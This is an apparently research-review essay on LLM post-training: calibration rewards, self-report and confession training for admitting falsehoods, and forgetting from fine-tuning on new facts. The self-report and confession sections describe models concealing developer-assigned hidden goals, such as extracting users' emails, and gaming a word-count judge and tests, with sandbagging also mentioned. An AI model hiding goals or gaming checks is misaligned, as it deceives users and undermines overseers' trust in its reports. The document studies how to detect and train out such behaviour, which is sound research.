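The proof describes the best possible policy, so any loss of accuracy must arise during training, before the model reaches that policy. Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on the tendency of confident answers to be right more often than doubtful ones, even in an overconfident model. An update that lowers average confidence by making confident answers less probable therefore also removes some correct ones. They show that, under these conditions, the update direction that most improves calibration partly opposes the one that most improves accuracy.

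RLCR could in principle avoid this conflict by changing only the stated confidence. But it gives one reward to the whole response, so a correct solution with a stated confidence of 0.2 earns 0.36, instead of the nearly 1 it would earn with high confidence. Training then gives less credit to every step of a sound solution because the confidence stated at the end was low.

Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), gives the reasoning and answer the usual correctness reward and gives the confidence a separate reward for being close to a target. Each reward affects only its own part of the text. The target is halfway between the success rate of the whole group of attempts and the result of the individual attempt, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If five of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.81 for a right attempt and 0.31 for a wrong one. Including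 the group's success rate makes the target less noisy than the individual result alone.

DCPO scored 60.8% across the five sets of maths problems, about the same as the plain correctness reward (60.4%), and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

DCPO's confidence reward has its own flaw because it uses the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. In the 60/40 example, a model that always answers A has a target of 0.8 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. If it can't tell which case applies, it minimises the average distance by always reporting 0.8, which is 20 points too high. This could help explain why Fan and colleagues got weaker results from DCPO. In their maths runs, DCPO kept its accuracy (72.2%, against 70.6% for the correctness reward) and improved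 discrimination from 0.775 to 0.848, but its ECE was 0.217, no better than the correctness reward's 0.199.

Fan and colleagues trace the problem to having models write their confidence as text. Models trained this way used only a few different numbers and often gave right and wrong answers the same one. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens for confidence and uses their relative probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1. It trains that probability directly with a squared error and trains the answer with reinforcement learning. It also gives extra weight to attempts whose result differed most from the model's confidence. In one maths run, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094. Without the extra weighting, accuracy was 72.1%. The result suggests that the loss of accuracy from calibration training is avoidable and comes from how RLCR combines its goals.

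Calibration can also improve without a reward for it. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict whether each of its attempts would succeed, then increased the training weight of attempts where the prediction was wrong. They added this to a form of informed self-distillation on science questions. By the end of training, the standard model failed on 34.2% of the attempts it expected to succeed. With reweighting, the rate was between 20.9% and 24.9%, depending on how strong the reweighting was. Average accuracy rose from 63.0% to between 64.0% and 65.8%, but a control that reweighted attempts at random reached 65.4%, so the predictions probably didn't cause that gain. The random control barely lowered the rate of overconfident failures, to 33.3%. Giving extra weight to all failures, whether or not the model expected them, lowered it to 25.0%, so most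 of the benefit may come from learning more from failures.

In one test, Ma and colleagues replaced DCPO's on-policy calibration training with an off-policy version. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223. Compared with removing the separate rewards, this change reduced accuracy slightly more and harmed calibration somewhat less. In this single comparison on one model, the source of the data mattered about as much as the design of the objective.

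## The case for outside data in teaching models to admit false statements

A model can make false statements about itself as well as about the world. It might deny that its last answer was wrong, or that it is pursuing a goal its user doesn't know about. Training on a model's own answers helps protect its factual accuracy. But in the most direct comparison so far, training on wrong answers from outside the model worked better than training on its own mistakes for teaching it to admit such things under pressure.

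### Self-report fine-tuning

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning in *Spilling the Beans*. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 385 high-school questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and turned every question into two short conversations. In one pair, a user asks for the term for cell death from injury. The assistant answers "Necrosis", which is right, in the first conversation and "Apoptosis" in the second. The user then asks whether the assistant was telling the truth, and it says yes in the first and no in the second. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations.

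The SFT loss covered everything the assistant wrote, including the wrong answers, so GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers about half the time as well as to admit them. On 400 new questions, the trained model gave false answers 39% of the time. When asked whether an answer in its own turn was true, it was right 96% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested whether admitting small factual errors would carry over to admitting larger secrets. They gave the model four long tasks in which the developer's instructions included a hidden goal and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, a travel assistant had to book only American Airlines flights, although they cost far more. In another, a tutor had to get the user's email address. The researchers then asked the model whether it had a secret objective and scored its replies with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hidden goals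 the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. Untrained GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it never admitted a hidden goal, while the trained model scored 0.98. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none.

The model needed to be trained on the wrong answers as well as the admissions. When Li and colleagues left the wrong answers in the conversations but applied the loss only to the admissions, the model revealed no details on any task. Before training on wrong answers, the model could already classify such answers as true or false with about 99% accuracy, so it had little to learn from the admissions alone. Training on the wrong answers alone lowered that accuracy to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that learning to answer falsely makes the model less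 truthful, which leaves something for training on the admissions to correct.

They call these errors "on-policy" because the trained model makes them itself. But the training text is off-policy by the usual definition, since GPT-4.1 would rarely have given those answers to an ordinary question.

### The same questions with own and outside errors

A model that gives false answers 39% of the time is unfit for ordinary use. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li, two of whom had worked on the original study, tried to remove this side effect by training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it already made.

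The experiment used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, that GPT-4.1 got right between 40% and 80% of the time over ten attempts. In one condition, the wrong answer in the training conversation came from the model's own failed attempts. In the other, it was a listed option that the model had never chosen. The questions, format and wording were otherwise identical. One version of the dataset showed the options (594 questions) and another left them out (488 questions). Both had two examples per question, presumably one right and one wrong, as in the original method.

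To test the models under pressure, Chaurasia and colleagues put a right or wrong answer in the model's turn, told the model to argue for it and hide any mistake, and then asked whether it had been truthful. Their score, called discrimination, is the percentage of wrong answers the model admitted to minus the percentage of right answers it disowned, so a model that confessed every time would score 0. This measure is different from AUROC.

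| | Untrained | Own errors | Outside errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under pressure to conceal | about 5 | 5 | 48 |
| Errors on questions GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | 9% | 11% | 48% |
| Rejects its own wrong answers | – | 47% | 27% |
| Rejects outside wrong answers | – | 89% | 89% |

The pressure test used 100 questions, about half with wrong answers, so the standard error of each score is at most 10 points. The 43-point gap is too large for the choice of questions to explain.

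Training a model on its own errors had some effect. Without any pressure, all three models readily admitted wrong answers. When Chaurasia and colleagues told the models only to defend their answer, the untrained model stopped admitting errors, but both trained models kept admitting them. The models differed most when they had to act as a tutor with a hidden goal, either getting the user's email address or steering the user to a particular link. The model trained on outside errors had a nearly perfect F1 when asked directly, and was the only one to reliably reveal its goal when asked open-ended questions.

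However, the tests may favour outside errors. In the pressure test, the researchers supplied the wrong answer, as they had in the outside-error training. In the tutoring tasks, the developer's instructions required secrecy, so a model that was merely less obedient would look more honest. Li and colleagues found that, on requests that didn't involve lying, the original method lowered GPT-4.1's compliance with developers' instructions from 72% to 61% when a user asked for the opposite. The drop came from training on the wrong answers. Li and colleagues doubt that this drop explains most of the gain in admissions, but Chaurasia and colleagues don't report compliance for their two conditions.

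In August 2026, Anthropic found a similar limit to learning from a model's own falsehoods. Its researchers got open models to lie in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to answer "did you lie?" AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. The study had no matching condition that used outside lies, so it is unclear whether those would have worked better.

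### Why outside errors damaged accuracy

Chaurasia and colleagues measured the damage using questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly before this training. After training with the original method, the model got 43% of them wrong, close to the 48% for their own version with outside errors.

Their post gives the untrained model's error rate on these questions as "essentially 0%" in its introduction and 9% in its results. Both could be right. The rate is zero by definition on the attempt used to select the questions, and a model that samples its answers will miss some of them on a second attempt. Training on the model's own errors raised the rate by only two points if the baseline is 9%, but by eleven if it is 0%. With either baseline, training on outside errors raised it far more.

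The most likely cause is that the training loss covered the wrong answers. The post describes the method as training the model to lie in half of its first answers. It doesn't say that the loss applied to the wrong answers in every version, but the error rates suggest that it did. For example, if GPT-4.1 gets a training question right 60% of the time, and SFT then fits one right and one wrong answer perfectly, its accuracy on that question would fall to 50%.

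| Answer | Before training | After own error | After outside error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Its usual mistake | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Other mistakes it makes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| An option it never chooses | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Both kinds of training leave the model wrong half the time on this question. But the model trained on its own error still gives only answers it found plausible before, which on a question it knows well would mean giving the right answer. The model trained on an outside error has learned to give an implausible answer half the time. If it also did this on questions it knows well, it would get about 50% of them wrong, close to the measured rate of 48%. If the loss had covered only the admissions, training would not have directly pushed the model towards wrong answers.

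The damage therefore says little about ordinary teacher data, which isn't false on purpose half the time.

A developer can also avoid the damage by leaving the model that does the work unchanged. Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 carry out the tasks, then gave the transcripts to the trained copy and questioned it. F1 fell only from 0.98 to 0.90, although the trained copy became easier to mislead when its instructions included an innocent cover story. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its normal work, so training the adapter can't change the model's ordinary answers.

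### Mistakes the model believes

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the advantage of outside errors, and neither held up.

One possible explanation was that the model believes its own mistakes, so a training example that calls them false doesn't teach it to admit something it knows. If so, mistakes that the model believes only weakly should work better. To test this, the researchers built one training set from mistakes that GPT-4.1 had made in 13% of its attempts on average, and another from mistakes it had made in 65%, with questions of matched difficulty. The two models trained on these sets did about equally well at admitting hidden goals, and both did much worse than the model trained on outside errors.

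That doesn't rule out belief. A model that gives an answer 13% of the time still finds it plausible, whereas it never gave the outside answers in ten attempts. The result may depend on whether the model would ever give the answer sincerely, not on how often. Chaurasia and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the model not believing an answer at all from the effect of the answer coming from outside.

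Both trained models rejected 89% of wrong answers from outside. This is evidence against the other explanation, that training on its own errors teaches a model only to reject its own answers, because such a model should accept wrong answers from outside. The model trained on its own errors also rejected more of its own wrong answers than the other model did, 47% against 27%. It may be the better of the two for a user who mainly wants a model to admit ordinary mistakes, but the comparison would need the rate at which each model rejected its own correct answers, which the post doesn't give.

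An experiment by Li and colleagues gives stronger evidence that belief matters. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. When the training conversations called that answer false and the correct one true, training mostly stopped helping the model admit hidden goals. When they swapped the labels, much of the benefit returned. Self-reports seem to carry over to new situations when they match what the model believes, even if they are factually wrong.

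GPT-4.1 itself wrote the wrong answers for the original method, as deliberate falsehoods. They had much the same effects, good and bad, as the options it never chose in the later study. So "outside" errors may matter because the model recognizes them as false, rather than because they came from elsewhere.

Training a model on its own sincere mistakes also seems to do little to make it less honest. In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen 2.5 32B infer the gender of bloggers from their writing, which it got wrong 29% of the time. They trained one copy on its own reasoning that reached the wrong answer and another on reasoning that reached the right one. The two copies were equally evasive on questions about topics censored in China. Africa and Pfau then selected 34 persuasive wrong responses, and a probe of the model's internal representations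 recovered the right gender in 74% of them. Training on these 34 responses made the model slightly more inclined to repeat the Chinese government's framing, but had no effect on the MASK test of lying under pressure.

### Confidence in an answer shown as the model's own

Models also judge an answer more favourably when it appears to be theirs. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They put the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message. They tested all four options for each question, so many of the answers in the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have given. The table shows how many percentage points more confident each model was when the answer appeared as its own.

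| How the model expressed confidence | Six open models, average | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The bias depends on where the answer appears in the chat, not on who wrote it. Chaurasia and colleagues put both kinds of wrong answer in the assistant's turn, so the bias alone can't explain why one kind worked better. It does help explain why models need training to admit errors at all.

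Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This lowered average expected calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 in the six open models. But confidence generally fell for right and wrong answers alike, so the lower error doesn't show that the models got better at telling them apart.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar "blind spot," in which models miss errors in their own output that they catch in outside text. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot rate was 41.4%. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made models more likely to correct it, so they had the ability but weren't using it.

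### Confession training at OpenAI

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train models to report on their own work. The model first completes a task and receives the usual reward. It then gets another message requesting a confession, in which it lists what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did it. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. Both the answer and the confession are on-policy, and the training doesn't deliberately reward wrong answers.

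The judge can make mistakes, so the method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests with a fake solution, so cheating earns more. If a false confession would also fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the place where it cheated.

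Barak and colleagues tested this with writing tasks that set the number of words in each sentence. They used a judge that was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting violations in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

In tests unlike the training tasks, confession training changed little when the model had behaved well. When the model had misbehaved, it more often admitted that it had failed an objective, where before it had often said it was unsure. This could reflect greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty. Results appeared to get worse on one test, which looked at deliberate underperformance. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

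These results show that training a model on its own output can teach it to make admissions that carry over to new tasks, but they don't contradict the GPT-4.1 comparison. In the word-count example, the model's private reasoning already included a note that its counts might not be exact, so it had grounds to doubt its answer. Barak and colleagues also found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. Both findings fit the idea that a model learns most from admitting what it already recognizes as false. Barak and colleagues leave for later work the question of whether confessions are more accurate about a model's own transcripts than about another model's.

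### Who writes the honest reply

Self-report training also needs an honest reply after the falsehood, and a model's own text seems to work better for this part. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen3 models that often make false statements about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, though they sometimes answer correctly. They fine-tuned the models on conversations about unrelated kinds of deception, applying the loss only to the final, honest reply. Conversations rewritten by the Qwen models generally worked better than Claude's originals.

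The best dataset for both models, however, used text from the 32-billion-parameter model, so it was off-policy for the 8-billion-parameter one. After training on it, the smaller model correctly gave 73% of the relevant facts over ten attempts at each question, up from 26%. Text from a closely related model was evidently similar enough to the smaller model's own for the training to work.

Casademunt and colleagues got this gain without training on any false statements, although Li and colleagues had found such training essential. This is probably because the Qwen models were already dishonest, whereas GPT-4.1 judged simple factual answers correctly and had to learn to give false ones before there was anything to correct.

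### What a replication could settle

The comparison of a model's own errors with outside errors covers only GPT-4.1 and mostly one random seed. Repeating it with several seeds would show how much the gap varies between training runs, and repeating it on other models would show whether the gap is specific to GPT-4.1.

Testing whether the model's belief in a false answer matters separately from who wrote it would require four kinds of wrong answers to the same questions: the model's sincere mistakes, its deliberate falsehoods, another model's obvious falsehoods, and another model's mistakes that the first model finds plausible. If deliberate falsehoods teach the model to admit false statements equally well whoever wrote them, the training data needs falsehoods the model can recognize, and it can write those itself. If another model's obvious falsehoods still work better, the source also matters.

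Researchers should run each version with and without the loss on the wrong answers, and test it for factual accuracy and obedience to unrelated instructions. With open models, they could also use probes to check what the model believes before and after training. The check after training is needed because, as *Did you lie?* explains, a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it or may repeat it by reflex, and it would not be lying in either case.

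## Do unfamiliar facts teach guessing or damage stored knowledge?

Gekhman and colleagues found that when fine-tuning teaches a model facts it didn't know, the model starts to get old facts wrong. Schulman's explanation is that unfamiliar examples teach the model to guess whenever it lacks an answer. A rival explanation is that storing new facts damages the old ones, which would be a form of catastrophic forgetting.

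The two explanations imply different remedies. If the model learns to guess, developers should leave out facts it doesn't know or train it to admit ignorance. In that case, the model's own filtered answers have a clear advantage over a teacher's. If learning new facts damages stored knowledge, developers can keep the teacher's answers, provided they protect what the model already knows.

The explanations also predict different errors. If the model learns a habit of guessing, the errors should appear mainly on questions it could never answer, and training on any unfamiliar fact should encourage them. If its stored knowledge is damaged, the errors should appear on questions it used to answer correctly, particularly when their subjects resemble those of the new facts. Damage caused by limited storage space, however, should affect all subjects alike and grow with the number of new facts.

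### Fifteen points of lost facts

Kaplan and colleagues designed their experiments to tell these explanations apart. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on facts such as which country a place is in. The model reliably knew 8,000 of these facts and didn't know another 8,000. They then tested it on other facts that it had reliably known before the fine-tuning.

Accuracy on the test facts reached 93% within two passes through the data, as the model got used to the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. A model trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from learning unknown facts, not from fine-tuning itself.

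Snapshot anchoring, which penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen earlier copy of itself, prevented most of this loss. The table compares it with other methods, each at its best setting.

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT with weight decay (keeps weights small) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| SFT with a penalty for moving the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
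| SFT of a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| SFT of the attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Snapshot anchoring | 93.4% | 90.8% |

With anchoring, accuracy on old facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. Anchoring worked about as well on two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Training only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This approach could suit a developer who wants to teach a format or a style.

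The model can learn a new fact while staying close to the copy. Suppose the copy gives the right answer to an unfamiliar question a probability of 0.02. SFT alone pushes that probability towards 1 and the probabilities of all other answers towards 0. If the penalty has the same weight as the SFT loss, the total loss is lowest when the right answer's probability is the average of the two targets, (1 + 0.02)/2, or 0.51. Every other answer keeps half its old probability. The right answer is now the most likely one, but training doesn't push its probability all the way to 1. Kaplan and colleagues sharpen both distributions before comparing them, which changes the numbers but not the overall pattern.

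All the training text was off-policy, so the benefit didn't require on-policy samples. But part of the training target still came from the model itself, because the penalty was forward KL with the frozen copy as the teacher.

The results were different for less secure knowledge. On facts the model had answered correctly with only some prompts, standard SFT cut accuracy from about 64% to 43%, while anchoring kept it at 58%. On facts the model had never given as its most likely answer, training only on well-known facts did the most harm, cutting accuracy from about 16% to below 5%, compared with 14% after standard SFT. A developer who removes every unfamiliar fact may therefore lose some knowledge that the model can barely recall.

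Models can still forget well-known facts when unknown facts are removed from the training data. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B only on facts that it partly knew. Afterwards, 21% of the facts that it had answered correctly with every prompt no longer met that standard, compared with 14% for Llama 3 8B. Some of these changes are noise because the test uses randomly chosen prompts, but retesting the model without this training suggested that the training caused a significant portion of them.

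### Invented places and random identifiers

To find the cause of the damage, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a country at random. Some places had names made from parts of real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With both kinds of name, the question format, countries and training settings were the same, and the model learned every new fact.

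Training on a million new facts about name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. With random identifiers instead, accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Changing the answers from countries to invented names or random labels made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with identifiers.

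They also tested intermediate cases by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. The table shows results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the cosine between the original model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
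|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against a general shortage of storage, since a million identifiers should take up as much room as a million names. It also counts against an indiscriminate habit of guessing, because both sets taught the model to answer questions whose answers it couldn't have known.

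However, the model might learn a selective habit of guessing a country whenever it sees an unfamiliar-looking place name. Bergadena looks like an obscure Italian town and Loc_fcfb46ee doesn't, so only Bergadena would teach a habit that affects real towns. Kaplan and colleagues write that the difference is "difficult to reconcile with a purely behavioral account", but the difference only rules out a habit that ignores what the question is about.

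Measurements of the model's internal representations support the view that unfamiliar facts damage stored knowledge. When the model learned places with name-like labels, its representations of real places moved by about 11% on a cosine scale. With random identifiers, or with anchoring, they moved by about 5%, and most of that movement happened while the model was learning the question format. Anchoring also worked when the penalty covered only the 76 most likely tokens at each position, which cut the loss from about 10 points to 3. A penalty on 76 random tokens had no effect. Preventing the loss therefore depended on keeping the model's relative preferences among plausible answers.

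### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory. Each subject x has a key kₓ, a list of d numbers that represents it inside the model. Each answer y has a direction u_y. The memory W is a sum with one term for every stored fact, which links the subject's key to the direction of its answer. When someone asks about x, the score of answer y is

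score = u_y · W kₓ,

and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

Now suppose the model trains on a new fact with subject j and answer a. One training step changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

change = η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h).

Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of all the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives those answers for subject j. The last term is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. If this happens often enough, Greece scores higher than Italy and the model gets Milan wrong.

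After M new facts, the account gives

chance of forgetting h ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d))), with S = M × average squared overlap.

The margin m is the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer before fine-tuning, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting increases with the number of new facts, their overlap with the old fact, and the learning rate. It decreases as the margin grows, which is consistent with the larger losses on partly known facts.

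The formula puts the four kinds of invented place in the right order, but the measured similarities don't fit its account of scale. If they stand for the overlaps, S is 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000, for a million random identifiers, and 0.71² × 10,000, or about 5,000, for 10,000 recombined names. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, yet they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the names. The formula would hold only if the identifiers' overlap with real cities were less than a tenth of the names' overlap, but the measured similarities put it at almost two thirds. Raw cosines may overstate the overlap if all the model's representations share a component. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative, meant to predict which facts are damaged more but not by how much.

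### An ordinary instruction dataset

Lists of isolated facts are unlike most fine-tuning data, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They checked factual knowledge with 229 questions that the model had reliably answered before training. They also gave the trained model 200 instructions and had a larger model compare the responses with reference answers.

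| | Responses preferred to the reference | Old facts right at the end | Change from the start of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 |
| Snapshot anchoring | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 |

The paper reports that accuracy fell 7.4 points under standard SFT, but it measures this from the highest accuracy that any run reached. Measured from where the run began, the loss is 2.6 points, or about six questions. The 5.7-point gap between SFT and anchoring at the end of training is better evidence that anchoring's benefit carries over to ordinary data. Anchoring's small advantage in response quality is within the variation between repeated tests.

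### Facts that survive but are harder to reach

Guessing and apparent damage could come from the same process, in which the model keeps a fact but stops using it. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, propose that a model can answer a question about someone's occupation either by recalling the person or by ignoring the name and giving a common occupation, such as actor. When the model knows a training fact only weakly, the name helps little, so fine-tuning strengthens the shortcut of ignoring it, which then overrides facts the model still holds.

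They prove that this can happen in a very small transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The network's stored facts don't change, but if it gives too little attention to the question's subject, it answers with something that only fits the type of question. Recall fails first for weakly stored facts. In simulations, training on obscure facts made recall worse even though the network had seen all of them in pre-training. Training Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on the better-known half of a dataset gave 4% to 7% higher accuracy than training them on the lesser-known half.

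Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found signs of the same shortcut in a larger model. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, and taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions in which one kind of fact, such as the degree subject, came only from the 1,000 people it hadn't been taught about. Its accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half for the people it knew. As the share of unknown facts rose, the model's attention to the person's name fell.

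In their most informative test, they trained a model on unknown facts and then on a small number of known ones, which reversed the damage. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on separate test facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. Accuracy also recovered for kinds of fact that the final examples didn't cover. The final examples included none of the test facts, so they couldn't have retaught them. The model must have kept those facts but stopped retrieving them.

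Dang and colleagues also found that the damage spread mainly through shared wording. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on questions worded almost the same as the training questions, and by 6 to 7 points on questions worded differently, whether or not the meaning was the same. Kaplan and colleagues attribute their result to overlap in meaning, but their invented names also share pieces with real ones, so similar spelling could explain part of the result.

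### Questions the model never knew

The Kaplan experiments tested the model only on facts it had previously known. The results therefore show that learning new facts can damage knowledge of old ones, but they don't show whether the model also learns to bluff on questions it could never answer.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied those questions. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but it can reduce its average loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. They call this an intelligent "blind guess":

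P_unf = the single distribution over answers that gives the lowest total loss on all the unfamiliar training examples.

It doesn't depend on the question. In SFT, it is simply how often each answer appears among the unfamiliar examples.

To test this, they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but half the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half had C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, and the second model's approached half B and half C. Both models still favoured the right answer on familiar questions.

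They then tried three sets of labels on trivia questions:

- With the true answer on every training question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar training questions, it gave that reply more and more often instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels but no link to familiarity, it gave that reply equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

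The last version is the control that the Wee and Baghdadi experiment lacked. It shows that the abstentions in the data have to be on the questions this particular model can't answer, and that their number alone isn't enough.

The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. When a right answer scored 2 points and both a wrong answer and an abstention scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a guess could not score lower than an abstention. When abstaining scored 0, the model abstained more and more often. Under that reward, an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above 60%.

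Kang and colleagues also found that the source of the data mattered when they trained a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. They used an automatic fact-checker to score text by Llama-2 7B and text by GPT-3.5, a stronger OpenAI model, and trained a separate reward model on each set. They then used each reward model to train Llama-2 7B.

| Share of facts that were true | SFT only | Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | Reward model trained on Llama-2's own text |
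|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots of books and films | 45% | 54% | 80% |

GPT-3.5 often writes true statements that Llama-2 can't verify, so a reward model built on Llama-2 and trained on them learns to give unfamiliar statements high scores. When Llama-2 writes about something it doesn't know, its statements are mostly false, so a reward model trained on those learns to give unfamiliar statements low scores. This is Schulman's argument applied to the reward model instead of the model that writes the answers. But Llama-2's text also resembles the answers that the reward model later has to score, which could account for some of the gain from training on it.

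These results show that models learn a default response to unfamiliar questions. They don't show that a model which already admits ignorance would stop doing so, because the experiments began with a pre-trained model that had no such habit. *SEAT* (2025) reports this change directly. Models that had acknowledged not knowing about unfamiliar subjects gave confident, invented answers about them after standard fine-tuning on other new facts. The proposed cause is that training damages the model by displacing the internal representations associated with abstaining. A model that bluffs hasn't necessarily learned to guess, since new facts may also damage its ability to recognize what it doesn't know.

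Examples of abstention can limit this side effect. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about 150 events. Raising the share of abstention examples in the data from 10% to 50% increased the abstention rate by nearly 53% and lowered question-answering accuracy by 6.2%.

### Forgetting as distance from the original model

Most post-training aims to teach skills, not facts, but it raises the same question about what the model loses. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets more the further training moves its behaviour from where it started, and that on-policy training moves it less.

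The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with either reinforcement learning or SFT. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no penalty for moving away from the original model. The SFT answers came from teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply for maths. A robot-control model showed the same difference.

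The best predictor of forgetting they tested was forward KL between the original model and the trained one, with the original as P, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-recognition network, a quadratic curve based on this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while curves based on changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

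Two further experiments in the small network tested whether the learning algorithm matters once the distance is fixed. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which set of correct labels lay closest to the original network's predictions and trained on it with SFT. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. In the second, they used SFT to train a network on the outputs of one that had gone through reinforcement learning, and it matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. Off-policy data can therefore cause as little forgetting as on-policy data if it stays close enough to what the model would have produced.

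A comparison on the chemistry questions shows that on-policy training usually stays closer to the original model because the model generates the training text itself. Reinforcement learning differs from SFT by using the model's own attempts and by lowering the probability of wrong ones. A version that trained only on the model's correct attempts, which amounts to rejection sampling fine-tuning with constant resampling, caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that lowered the probability of wrong answers but used outside text caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

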